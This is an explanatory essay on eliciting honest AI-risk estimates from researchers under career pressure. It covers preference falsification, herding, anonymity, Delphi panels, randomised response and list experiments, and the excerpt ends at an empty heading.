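# Eliciting sincere AI risk judgments from researchers whose careers and reputations are at stake

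## Why might a researcher's public statement about AI risk differ from what they believe?

Outsiders who want to know how dangerous artificial intelligence is tend to ask the people who build it. Those people's salaries, shares, grants and friendships depend in part on what they answer. Survey researchers, economists and political scientists have worked for decades on getting honest answers from people with something to gain or lose by them. Their methods include anonymous questionnaires, indirect questions, payments for accurate forecasts and confidential interviews. AI risk is a hard case for all these methods because nobody can look up the right answer and the pressures on researchers don't all favor the same answer.

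### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, and that he heard the same people express fear in private. Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic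 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Hubinger still held the job he was describing, and was neither leaking information nor leaving disgruntled.

Hubinger's post is evidence about Hubinger alone, but Coxon claims that thousands of other people understate in public what they say in private. How could an outsider check that?

One way to check a researcher's public statement is to ask colleagues. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon in a personal capacity and added that more senior employees are more concerned. But Marks and Coxon are only two named employees at a company with more than 5,000, and both study AI safety for a living. Coxon himself wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized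 the civilizational stakes", so any claim that "the people building AI" are worried applies to a much smaller group than the phrase suggests. Axios's reporters had talked to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly spooked, but still told readers that the warnings were impossible to validate.

One could also look at what the speaker gave up. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, counted this in his favour but complained that he offered no specifics a regulator could act on. Giving up the shares is decent evidence that Coxon meant what he said, though he still held shares in OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence of what the colleagues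 who stayed believe.

### Pressures in both directions

A person's *sincere judgment* is the answer they would give if no one could reward or punish them for it. Someone can sincerely put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and be badly wrong. A person's *public position* is what they say under their own name to an audience that can affect their career. An *outside incentive* is any reward or penalty that an employer, a funder, or anyone else outside the survey or forecasting scheme attaches to an answer.

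*Sensitivity bias* is the change in people's reported answers caused by their fears or hopes about how others will react. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue that it arises only when four conditions all hold: the respondent has some person or organisation in mind, thinks this party could learn or infer the answer, thinks it prefers a particular answer, and expects to be worse off for not giving it. Their examples include employers. AI researchers often have several audiences in mind that want different answers.

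Researchers may have financial and career reasons to understate their alarm. Staff at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) often own part of it, and a remark that frightens customers or brings on regulation could make their shares worth less. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. Promotion depends on managers who may prefer discretion, and the next job depends on people the researcher has not met yet. One applicant who described Anthropic's hiring interview to Axios for *Scoop* (2026) insisted on anonymity for fear of hurting future job opportunities, even though the subject was share prices, which is less sensitive than extinction. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 dispute the company's reasons, but anyone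 now deciding whether to speak can count dismissal as a risk whichever side is right. An academic may own no shares and still depend on referees and hiring committees who regard talk of extinction as science fiction.

Even full-time safety advocates have a reason to withhold their views. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe complained that too many people they spoke to privately wanted progress towards human-level AI to stop but would not say so publicly. These people feared that if they voiced a belief that sounded extreme, others would not listen to the smaller proposals they thought feasible.

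Researchers can also be rewarded for expressing alarm. A safety organisation depends on donors who think the danger is grave, so an employee who came to think it slight would undermine the funding for their own salary by saying so. Alarm can also bring attention. Coxon's post drew over 150 million views in two days, and he went on a media tour the day he published it. Belonging may matter more than either, since AI safety is a movement as well as a research field. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), a paper about political revolutions, lists camaraderie, social support and a sense of importance among the benefits that members of a movement give one another.

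Companies can also profit from a product that sounds powerful. Axios cites critics who say Anthropic and OpenAI hype the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as incumbents. Coxon denied in advance that his warning was a marketing stunt. Securities law gives companies another reason to mention risks, since those selling shares to the public must disclose them to investors. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which a careful lawyer might include whatever the executives believed.

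The same statement can therefore seem to help or hurt a researcher's employer. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale, for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. Knowing that he had incentives does not settle which way they pushed him. He deserves extra credence if the post was a blunder, because he was speaking against his employer's interest, and less if it was marketing.

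### Lying, silence, vagueness and who takes the job

If a journalist finds little worry in the public statements of a lab's staff, the worried staff may simply have stayed silent. Some staff may lie, saying the probability of catastrophe is 2% when they believe it is 20%, but most seem to have little reason to lie when silence is safer. Most employees of any company never publish a probability of catastrophe, and their silence is consistent with any belief about the risk.

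Vague wording is harder to catch because it can mislead without being false. A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's post cited OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate committee in May 2023. A senator quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then moved on to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. When the committee returned to his worst fear, he said it was that "we cause significant harm to the world". A listener could take that to mean either human extinction or a decade of job losses.

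Leahy and Gabe call this lying. Several commenters objected that hiding a belief may mislead people without being a lie, and that a person can honestly campaign for a second-best policy. Another commenter suggested that many people who do not say AI progress should stop may not believe it should, in which case the demand for candour becomes an accusation against anyone who disagrees. When a researcher publicly puts the risk at 1%, outsiders cannot tell from the statement alone whether it is sincere or conceals a private estimate of 20%.

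Self-selection can produce a misleading picture even when nobody conceals anything. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and Nolan reports that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. Even if everyone at such a company answered honestly, their average answer would be a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Selection might even explain Marks's remark about seniority, at least at Anthropic. If the early hires arrived worried and are now the senior staff, concern will rise with rank whether or not senior people know anything alarming that junior people don't. Departures can lower the average level of concern among those who remain, as when Coxon, who was worried,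 left the industry altogether.

These cases need different remedies. Privacy may help with lies and some of the silence, and a precise question deals with vagueness. Neither addresses self-selection, so a survey also has to reach people who never joined the company or have left.

### Preference falsification and herding

Timur Kuran, an economist, uses the term *preference falsification* for publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one a person holds privately. He identifies the private preference with the position the person would take in a secret ballot. In his model people choose a public position *y*, given a private preference *x*, to get the most from the sum of two terms:

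*V* = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*)

*R* is the benefit of being known to hold *y*, and *N* is the satisfaction of not betraying one's own view. *R* grows with the number of people already on that side, and Kuran thinks this is why revolutions take everyone by surprise. Many people can dislike a government and still support it in public, until some minor event leads a few of them to oppose it openly, which makes it easier for the next few, and so on. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure. He fell from power 16 months later. Before such a cascade, a society can be in pluralistic ignorance, in which many people hold a view and each wrongly thinks few others do.

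Leaders of a cause also have reasons to sound surer than they are. Kuran recounts that Ayatollah Khomeini publicly declared that the monarchy was about to collapse while confiding to close associates that he doubted it.

Economists have a second account of why experts sound alike. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they privately know, a pattern called *reputational herding*. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, says they do this to share the blame, because a manager who errs along with everyone else looks better than one who errs alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that, except in a special case, herding does not require able managers to make correlated mistakes, contrary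 to what Scharfstein and Stein had thought.

Their simplest example also applies to AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that everyone starts out thinking the risk is 55% likely to be small, and each researcher has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. The first researcher finds her evidence reassuring and says the risk is small. The second has evidence of danger, but it is only as strong as hers, so the two cancel out and he is back at 55%. He also says "small" because that answer is more likely to make him look competent. A careless listener counts two reassuring experts, though only the first researcher's statement conveyed her evidence.

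If a researcher has come to believe the view he adopted from his colleagues, a secret ballot won't reveal his own contrary evidence, because he will give the same answer in private. Herding can therefore distort what researchers sincerely believe as well as what they say. It may also distort judgments about extinction more than judgments about investment. In models of herding among investors, investment results eventually show who was right. Nobody will learn who was right about extinction in time to adjust a researcher's reputation, so evaluators have to rely heavily on whether he agrees with respected colleagues.

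### A simple model of what people report

The model below is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. A person believes the probability of catastrophe is *p*. In their surroundings there is a safe answer *s*, the one that brings no trouble. They report the number *r* that makes this total cost smallest:

*a*(*r* − *p*)² + *c*(*r* − *s*)²

Here *a* measures how much they mind departing from their own belief, and *c* how much they mind departing from the safe answer. Setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero gives 2*a*(*r* − *p*) + 2*c*(*r* − *s*) = 0, and so

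*r* = (*ap* + *cs*) / (*a* + *c*)

The public estimate is a weighted average of the researcher's belief, *p*, and the safe answer, *s*, with weights *a* and *c*. If *p* = 20%, *s* = 2%, *a* = 1 and *c* = 2, the researcher reports 8%. With the same weights, someone at a safety organisation who believes 5%, but works where the safe answer is 20%, reports 15%. Anyone comparing the two public estimates would wrongly conclude that the second person is more worried.

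An outsider also cannot infer what a researcher believes from the figure they report. Someone who reports 8% could believe 20% and be under heavy pressure, believe 14% and be under lighter pressure (*c* = 1), or believe 8% and be under none.

The formula does help to sort the methods. Anonymity lowers *c*, and cutting it from 2 to 0.5 raises the first person's report from 8% to 14%. Paying for accuracy raises *a*. Raising *a* from 1 to 4 while *c* stays at 2 also gives a report of 14%, since only the ratio of the two matters. Questions about peers avoid the trade-off by asking for someone else's *p*, which is less dangerous to reveal. They collect second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe, and these can be mistaken. Coxon's post answered a question of this kind, but it came from a single person whom nobody had sampled or scored.

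Kuran's model differs in that people earn a reputational reward only for joining one of two camps, so they report an extreme position instead of adjusting their answer slightly. If the argument over AI splits into two camps, reports may cluster at "negligible" and "probable doom", and the weighted average will describe them badly.

### Why no one can check the answer

For some sensitive questions, researchers can measure bias directly by comparing people's answers with electoral rolls or laboratory results. Blair and colleagues cite early American election studies in which respondents overreported voting by 10 to 15 percentage points, and a review which found that 30–70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their use. There is no such record of what Hubinger's colleagues believe. Prelec (2004) writes in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* that there are no public criteria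 for telling whether subjective judgments are truthful.

A survey team can then test for pressure only indirectly, for example by promising anonymity to a random half of its respondents and comparing their average answer with that of the other half. In the example above, the average would be 14% with anonymity and 8% without it. That difference would show that respondents were under pressure to give lower numbers, but not that their sincere answer was 20%.

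A researcher may not have a settled belief about AI risk. Blair and colleagues have to assume that each respondent holds one definite true value, and they note that this assumption fails for people with no settled view. Axios observes that inside a lab, a "10% chance of doom" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses the number that way might say 5% or 20% next week, even if nobody pressured them.

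People may also answer insincerely when asked whether they hide their views. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* describes confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, 88% of whom said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they really did. A commenter asked whether that answer might also be preference falsification.

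## How much does anonymity change what experts say?

The Northwestern and Michigan students told interviewers that they had faked their views. The interviews were confidential but not anonymous, so the interviewers knew who had said what. Survey organisers often use "anonymous" and "confidential" interchangeably, but a respondent with a career to lose has good reason to care about the difference.

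### Four levels of protection

When experts answer publicly under their own names, anyone can see what they said, including future employers. In a *confidential* survey, the collector knows who gave each answer but promises not to reveal it. As long as that promise holds, nobody else learns who said what, but respondents have to trust the collector to prevent leaks and to resist court orders and funders who ask for names.

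Some collectors publish *pseudonymous* answers, with a fixed code in place of each name. Readers can follow one respondent for years without knowing who it is, but if the code is linked to a name even once, all of that person's answers are exposed. An answer is strictly *anonymous* only if no one, including the collector, can link it to a person. The respondent then has no reason to fear repercussions, but may still want to influence the published result.

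Anonymity arrangements act on only one of the four conditions that Blair and colleagues set for sensitivity bias, the respondent's belief that somebody could learn or infer the answer. An employee who doesn't believe the promise of anonymity will answer as if their name were attached, however good the encryption is.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, the best-known "anonymous" panel in economics, is not strictly anonymous. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the survey every quarter, names the participants but releases their individual forecasts under code numbers (Croushore, 2010, *Philadelphia Fed Forecasting Surveys*). The bank knows who gave each forecast and keeps it confidential, so the forecasts are pseudonymous to everyone else.

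### Economic forecasters with and without their names

Experts' stated views could be more alike in public than in private, but economists have also found reasons to expect the reverse. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) works out how forecasters would behave under different kinds of reward. In an invented example of how its formulas work, everyone starts out expecting growth of 2%. One forecaster has private evidence that points to 6%, and this evidence is exactly as reliable as the shared expectation.

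If she is honest she splits the difference and says 4%. If she wants to look well informed, and her audience takes forecasts at face value, she says 3%. Well-informed people tend to receive evidence close to the truth, and her best guess at the truth is 4%, so she pretends that her evidence pointed to 4% and splits the difference again. (An audience that sees through this trick learns only whether her evidence was high or low.) If she is competing with a great many others for a prize that goes to the closest forecast, she says about 4.5%. Her expected prize from forecasting *c* is proportional to

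*q*(*c*) / *γ*(*c*)

Here *q*(*c*) is how likely she thinks growth of *c* is, and *γ*(*c*) is how densely her rivals' forecasts would cluster around *c* if growth were *c*. She would share the prize with fewer rivals far from 2%, so she has an incentive to move her forecast away from 2%.

Naming forecasters can therefore make their forecasts more similar or more spread out, depending on what their audience rewards. An AI researcher hoping for tenure may be like the forecaster who says 3%, and one competing for television interviews may be like the forecaster who says 4.5%.

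Owen Lamont, an economist who had once worked for a forecasting firm, tested whether economists aimed only for accuracy in the forecasts that *Business Week* printed each year under their names. If they did, he reasoned, their age shouldn't matter. *The Numbers Game* (University of Chicago Magazine, 1996) describes his sample of 118 economists and 15 statistical models from 1971 to 1992. It reports that with every ten years of extra experience, forecasters strayed a further 0.22 percentage points from the average forecast of economic growth, a figure that was itself often only 2 or 3%. The effect was strongest among 11 people who founded consulting firms bearing their own names, while forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) adds that the more radical forecasts were generally less accurate, so accuracy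 fell as forecasters became more established.

In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Stark (1997) responded to an early version of Lamont's paper by running a similar test on the Philadelphia panel. His results contradicted Lamont's. Croushore cites the contrast in support of anonymity, arguing that forecasters managed their reputations only where readers could see their names. But Stark pointed to a methodological difference between the two surveys, and thought a more general theory of forecasting could account for both sets of results. The panels also contained different people, who had chosen which survey to join.

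Ottaviani and Sørensen learned from both Croushore and Lamont that forecasters often seem to send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have already prepared for the public, which is another reason to doubt the comparison. Reusing the numbers saves trouble, and a forecaster who sent different ones might worry that the survey's editor would notice. Removing the name from a number chosen for the public does not make it sincere. A researcher who has given a probability of doom on a podcast will probably repeat it in an anonymous questionnaire.

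Later studies of forecasters have reached conflicting results. In *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?*, Clements (2015) found that members of the Philadelphia panel tended to exaggerate, except in forecasts for the very near future, when they tended to herd. In *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, Clements (2018) found little evidence of either in the panel's forecasts from 1981 to 2013 and showed how the usual tests can mislead. If forecasters differ only because they use different statistical models or have different hunches about the long run, anyone far above the average will usually turn out to be too high, just as if they had exaggerated on purpose. Estimates of extinction risk probably also vary a lot for such reasons, so their wide spread is poor evidence that anyone is exaggerating deliberately.

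### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

A change of rules at the US Federal Reserve comes closer to an experiment. Staff had taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the target for short-term interest rates, since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the tapes were then erased. Most learned in October 1993, as Congress pressed the Fed, that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publishing the discussions would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed still agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Members who had spoken freely for years would now see their words published under their names. The same could happen to anyone who answers a confidential survey if its records survive.

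Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, asked whether the change made members less willing to disagree. They coded what each member said about Greenspan's proposed interest rate in meetings from 1989 to 1997, and found less spoken disagreement after 1993, even after allowing for the state of the economy. Members also became less likely to object aloud and then vote in favour. They found no change in the votes, which the Fed had always published. This is consistent with publicity discouraging spoken dissent, because only the discussion had newly become public.

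Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared how the 19 people on the committee when the news broke spoke in the roughly four years before and after it. In the debate on interest rates, members made about one fewer statement per meeting, down 16% from an average of 6.3, and asked 29% fewer questions. They also used 30% more words and 45% more numbers, which suggests they arrived with prepared speeches.

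The economy also changed over those years, so Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers, who had more to prove, with veterans. Newcomers cut their statements by a further 34% and their questions by a further 52% relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. When the researchers pretended that the change had come in October 1990, they found almost no such differences, so the gap seems to date from 1993. The effect on open dissent was smaller. Newcomers became 3.5% more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan's proposal, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's coding of dissent.

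Publication also seems to have made newcomers work harder. In the discussion of economic conditions, which members prepare for in advance, they used 48% more numbers relative to veterans and raised a wider range of topics. The topics they raised also became better predictors of what their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, discussed at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues infer that the newcomers had more to contribute, and conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. That conclusion may be too generous, because a newcomer who had learned to anticipate Greenspan's interests would also look influential on this measure.

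These findings may carry over only partly to AI labs, because the committee was never anonymous. Before 1993 its members still had to disagree with Greenspan to his face, which was risky in itself. In a book published in 1987, Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis Fed, said that a young, career-minded colleague with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". The Fed studies measure what happens when experts who already answer to a boss gain an outside audience. An AI researcher who fears a manager more than the newspapers needs protection from the manager, and we can't tell from the transcripts how much that protection would change what the researcher says.

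### The Delphi method

The Delphi method keeps panellists anonymous to one another. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s for military forecasting. A coordinator sends every panellist the same questions separately and collects numerical answers with reasons. The coordinator then circulates a summary, typically the median, the spread and the main arguments, without saying who made which argument. Panellists revise their answers, and the process repeats for another round or two. Because panellists can't tell whether an argument came from a Turing Award winner or a graduate student, they have to judge it on its content.

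Asking researchers separately can reveal evidence that herding hides, as an extension of the earlier example shows. Five researchers now speak in turn, each starting with a 55% belief that the risk is small and holding evidence that is 60% reliable. The first has reassuring evidence and the other four have evidence of danger. The first two say "small", as before. The third realises that the second would have said "small" whatever his evidence, so she learns nothing from his answer and also says "small", as do the remaining two. An observer hears five reassuring experts. If the five answer separately, as in the first round of a Delphi study, four of them say "large". Combining all their evidence gives a 73% chance that the risk is large.

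Most of the effect there came from answering separately, and later rounds can undo some of it. A panellist who wrote 30% and sees a median of 5% may drift towards 5% after learning only that her view is unusual. Nobody can punish her for keeping her estimate, but she may doubt herself, and the coordinator will then record a consensus that argument did little to produce. It is safer to publish the first-round answers alongside the final ones, and to trust a revision more when the panellist can name the argument that caused it. Hiding names also works less well in a small field, where a panellist may recognise a colleague's favourite argument from two lines of text. The coordinator normally knows who wrote what, so a Delphi panel gives its members confidentiality at best, not full anonymity.

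### Re-identification

A set of answers with the names deleted can still identify people through details such as employer, role and seniority. Working out who gave an answer from such details is called *re-identification*. If a lab with 1,200 staff runs a survey that records one of 4 roles, 5 grades and 6 lengths of service, there are 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 possible combinations, with an average of 10 people in each.

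An average of ten people per cell doesn't protect everyone, because staff are not spread evenly. If only 12 people hold the top grade and they are distributed at random across its 4 × 6 = 24 cells, seven or eight of them will, on average, be alone in a cell. Anyone with a staff list can then identify their answers. These senior people are also the ones whose views outsiders would most like to know. Even a full cell can expose its members. If all ten people in it put the risk above 10%, their employer learns that each of them holds that view, even without knowing which form is whose.

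The lab could leave out grade, which would reduce the survey to 24 cells averaging 50 people. But then nobody could use it to check Samuel Marks's remark that more senior employees are more concerned. Survey teams also need background details to judge whether the people who replied resemble those who didn't, so every detail they leave out to protect anonymity makes the results harder to interpret.

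Fixed codes can also reveal who respondents are. If forecasters send the Philadelphia Fed the same numbers they publish elsewhere, a reader could match an economist's public forecasts to a code and then look up everything else filed under it. An AI researcher who had told an interviewer that the chance of catastrophe was 37% would be just as easy to identify if they repeated that number in a survey with fixed codes.

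An employee who has to enter a team, grade and start date may decide that a survey isn't really anonymous without calculating the odds of being identified. They may then give the safe answer or leave the survey unfinished. Randomised response, which deliberately adds chance to each answer, is meant to protect people even when the collector knows who they are.

### What names are good for

Anonymity also removes accountability. In a 1993 article that Ottaviani and Sørensen quote, Croushore conceded that unnamed forecasters can't claim credit for good forecasts or be blamed for bad ones, and that some economists therefore expect their forecasts to be less accurate. The Fed's newcomers prepared more once they had an audience, which suggests that the worry is reasonable.

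Carelessness could cancel the benefit of anonymity. In the weighted-average model, anonymity raised a researcher's report from 8% to 14% by cutting *c*, the weight on the safe answer. If anonymity also makes her careless about her own belief, so that *a*, the weight on that belief, falls from 1 to 0.25, her report returns to 8%.

Exaggeration is a worse problem than carelessness when the subject is as political as AI. An anonymous respondent who wants regulation can write 90% while believing 10%, and no one will hold the number against them. Suppose that 100 researchers all believe 10%. If ten of them write 90%, the average rises to 18%. If ten who oppose regulation write 0% instead, the average only falls to 9%. When honest answers are mostly low, there is far more room to exaggerate upwards than downwards. The median stays at 10% in both cases, which is a good reason to report it, although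 a large enough group of exaggerators could move it too.

The Philadelphia Fed partly remedies this with code numbers, which let it follow each forecaster's record. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, panellists typically keep their places if their long-run accuracy is satisfactory. No one can keep such a record for forecasts of human extinction. A survey team could add questions that will soon have known answers, such as next year's benchmark scores, and see whether the people with extreme views on extinction get those badly wrong. Large errors would be a reason to discount their views on extinction. A good record would show that they were careful about benchmarks, but not that they were sincere about extinction.

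Unnamed respondents also find it harder to hold the person running a survey to account. Joseph Livingston, a Philadelphia journalist, ran another survey of unnamed forecasters for decades. Croushore recounts that when new figures came out after the forecasters had replied, Livingston sometimes adjusted their forecasts before printing them, which made them look better than they were. The economist John Carlson noticed and obtained the original forecasts from him, but by then other economists had published research based on the adjusted ones. If the forecasters had been named, they would probably have complained about the altered numbers.

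### Assigning names at random

None of these studies of forecasters and central bankers randomly assigned people to answer with or without their names, and none included AI researchers. Ottaviani and Sørensen proposed pooling forecasts from named and unnamed surveys, but that would still compare panels whose members had chosen to join them. A survey team could test the effect of anonymity on AI researchers by promising it to a random half of one sample and telling the other half that their names will appear beside their answers.

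Suppose the team expects 10% of the named group to say that the risk of extinction is above some threshold, and wants to be able to detect a rise to 20% in the anonymous group. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.1 and *p*₂ = 0.2, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 people per group. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 15%, would take about 680 per group, which would be hard to recruit in a field where busy people ignore most questionnaires.

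Refusals could bias the comparison. Suppose each group has 200 people, 40 of them worried, and half of the worried people in the named group decline to take part once they hear the terms. Even if everyone who takes part answers truthfully, the named group will show 20 worried people out of 180, or 11%, against 20% in the anonymous group. The team can reduce this problem by asking people to accept either condition before it assigns them, and by counting those who drop out afterwards. But people who agree in advance that they might be named are probably the least afraid of it, so the test would understate the pressure on everyone else.

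Opposite pressures could also cancel out in an average. In the weighted-average model, anonymity raises the lab employee's report from 8% to 14% and lowers the safety organisation employee's from 15% to 10%. The average moves only from 11.5% to 12%, so a team that looked only at the average would conclude that anonymity hardly matters. To detect the two effects, the team would have to randomise within each kind of employer and analyse each separately, which would take about 200 people per group for each kind of employer.

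Even if lab staff gave clearly higher risk estimates anonymously, they might be either less afraid to speak or more willing to exaggerate. A general shift from 2% to 8% would suggest relief from pressure, while a new cluster at 95% would look more like campaigning. It would also help to ask anonymous and named respondents some questions that time will settle. If the anonymous group answered those more accurately, that would be a reason to prefer its answers on extinction too, though people may have stronger motives to exaggerate about extinction than about next year's benchmarks.

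## Can a survey hide a person's answer even from those who run it?

A confidential survey protects staff only as long as the people holding the answers keep them secret. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed having respondents add chance to their own answers, so that the collector never holds a reliable record of what any one person thinks. A leak or a court order would then expose very little. Warner's respondents used a spinner marked with two letters. The later forced-answer design can use an ordinary die and is easier to follow.

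### Randomised response

Suppose a survey asks staff at a frontier lab whether they put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Each person rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a one must answer yes, and anyone who rolls a six must answer no, whatever they believe. Everyone else tells the truth.

The collector doesn't know what any individual rolled, but does know that about a sixth of the group had to say yes and that about two thirds answered truthfully. If *π* is the share of staff who hold the view and *λ* is the share who say yes, then

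*λ* = 1/6 + (2/3)*π*, and so *π* = (*λ* − 1/6) × 3/2

If 30% say yes, the estimate is (0.30 − 1/6) × 3/2 = 20%. In a group of 300 people, 90 of them would say yes. About 50 of those rolled a one, which leaves 40 from the 200 or so who answered truthfully, or 20%.

A manager who finds a "yes" beside an employee's name can't tell whether the employee meant it or the die required it. Of the 90 people who said yes, about 50 hold the view and 40 don't. The answer still raises the chance that this employee is worried from 20% to 56%. The forced noes give similar cover to people who fear being suspected of the opposite view, such as an employee of a safety organisation who privately thinks the risk is small.

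This protection weakens if a survey repeats the question. Someone who says yes twice, after separate rolls, is 86% likely to hold the view. Warner suggested measuring income by asking about each of five income classes in turn. A survey could do the same with probabilities of catastrophe, but every extra roll would reveal a little more about each person.

### List experiments

A list experiment needs no die. The survey team splits respondents into two halves at random and shows one half a list of harmless statements. The other half sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. Respondents report only how many statements are true of them. A list for frontier-lab staff might read:

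- I use an AI model for work on most days.
- I would like to work from home every day.
- I would like to work in the office every day.
- I would rather read a paper than watch a talk about it.
- *(second half only)* I think there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans.

If the average count is 1.9 in the half with the short list and 2.1 in the half with the long one, the difference of 0.2 implies that 20% agree with the sensitive statement. This works only if people count honestly and if adding that statement doesn't change how they respond to the others.

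A person who agrees with all five statements, or none, reveals their view by giving the count. No honest respondent will answer five, because nobody wants to be both at home and in the office every day. Few will answer zero, because nearly everyone at an AI lab will agree with the opening statement. The harmless statements should also be ones that the employer can't look up. Otherwise, a lab could use its personnel files to work out how many of them are true of someone and subtract that number from the person's count.

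### The price in precision

Both methods hide individuals by adding noise, which makes the estimate for the whole group less certain. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. For 300 respondents and a true share of 20%, the calculations are:

- direct question: √(0.2 × 0.8 / 300) = 2.3 percentage points
- forced-answer design: 1.5 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 300) = 4.0 points
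- list experiment: √(1/150 + 1/150) = 11.5 points, if the counts in each half have a standard deviation of one

| Design | Range containing 95% of estimates | Respondents needed to match 300 direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 15% to 25% | 300 |
| Forced-answer | 12% to 28% | about 890 |
| List experiment | −3% to 43% | 7,500 |

A list experiment with 300 respondents couldn't reliably distinguish a lab where a fifth of the staff are worried from one where nobody is.

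Few surveys of AI researchers get many more replies than that. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a survey sent to 3,030 machine-learning researchers, of whom 524 (17%) completed at least part of it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) split AI researchers into three groups of 168 to 179. At a 17% response rate, a team would have to contact about 44,000 people to get 7,500 replies, and the frontier labs together probably employ only a few thousand researchers.

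Even a perfect response rate wouldn't remove the noise these methods add. If all 3,000 researchers in a population answered a direct question, there would be no sampling error. A forced-answer survey of the same 3,000 would still have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and a list experiment about 3.6 points.

In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists with different harmless statements, and the sensitive statement appears in only one of them. Blair and colleagues estimate that this design halves the variance, which would cut the standard error for 300 people from 11.5 points to about 8. They also find that comparing subgroups takes very large samples. With 2,000 respondents, two groups must differ by more than 20 points before a standard list experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A list experiment is therefore a poor way to test Samuel Marks's remark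 that senior staff at Anthropic worry more than junior staff.

### How much people usually hide

The extra noise is worth accepting only if direct answers are badly biased. Blair and colleagues gathered 264 list experiments conducted up to the end of 2017 and compared each with a direct question on the same subject. Direct answers were too low by an average of 3.5 points (a figure from the *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*) where the original researchers expected people to hide something, and about 12 points too high where they expected people to claim too much. People overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 points, but the average bias on racial, religious and sexual prejudice was indistinguishable from zero.

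These figures measure the gap between two kinds of question, so they are only as reliable as the list experiments behind them. It is also unclear which subject AI risk most resembles. A lab can fire its staff but not imprison them, and few people risk their jobs by admitting a prejudice to a pollster.

According to the errata, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is likely to be more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points. Blair and colleagues judged that 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

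For the 300 lab staff, the same reasoning gives the list experiment a threshold of about 11 points. If 20% of them are worried, more than half of those would have to deny it for the list experiment to be the better choice. The threshold for the forced-answer design is only about 3 points, or roughly one worried person in six denying it, provided that everyone follows the instructions.

### Tests against known answers

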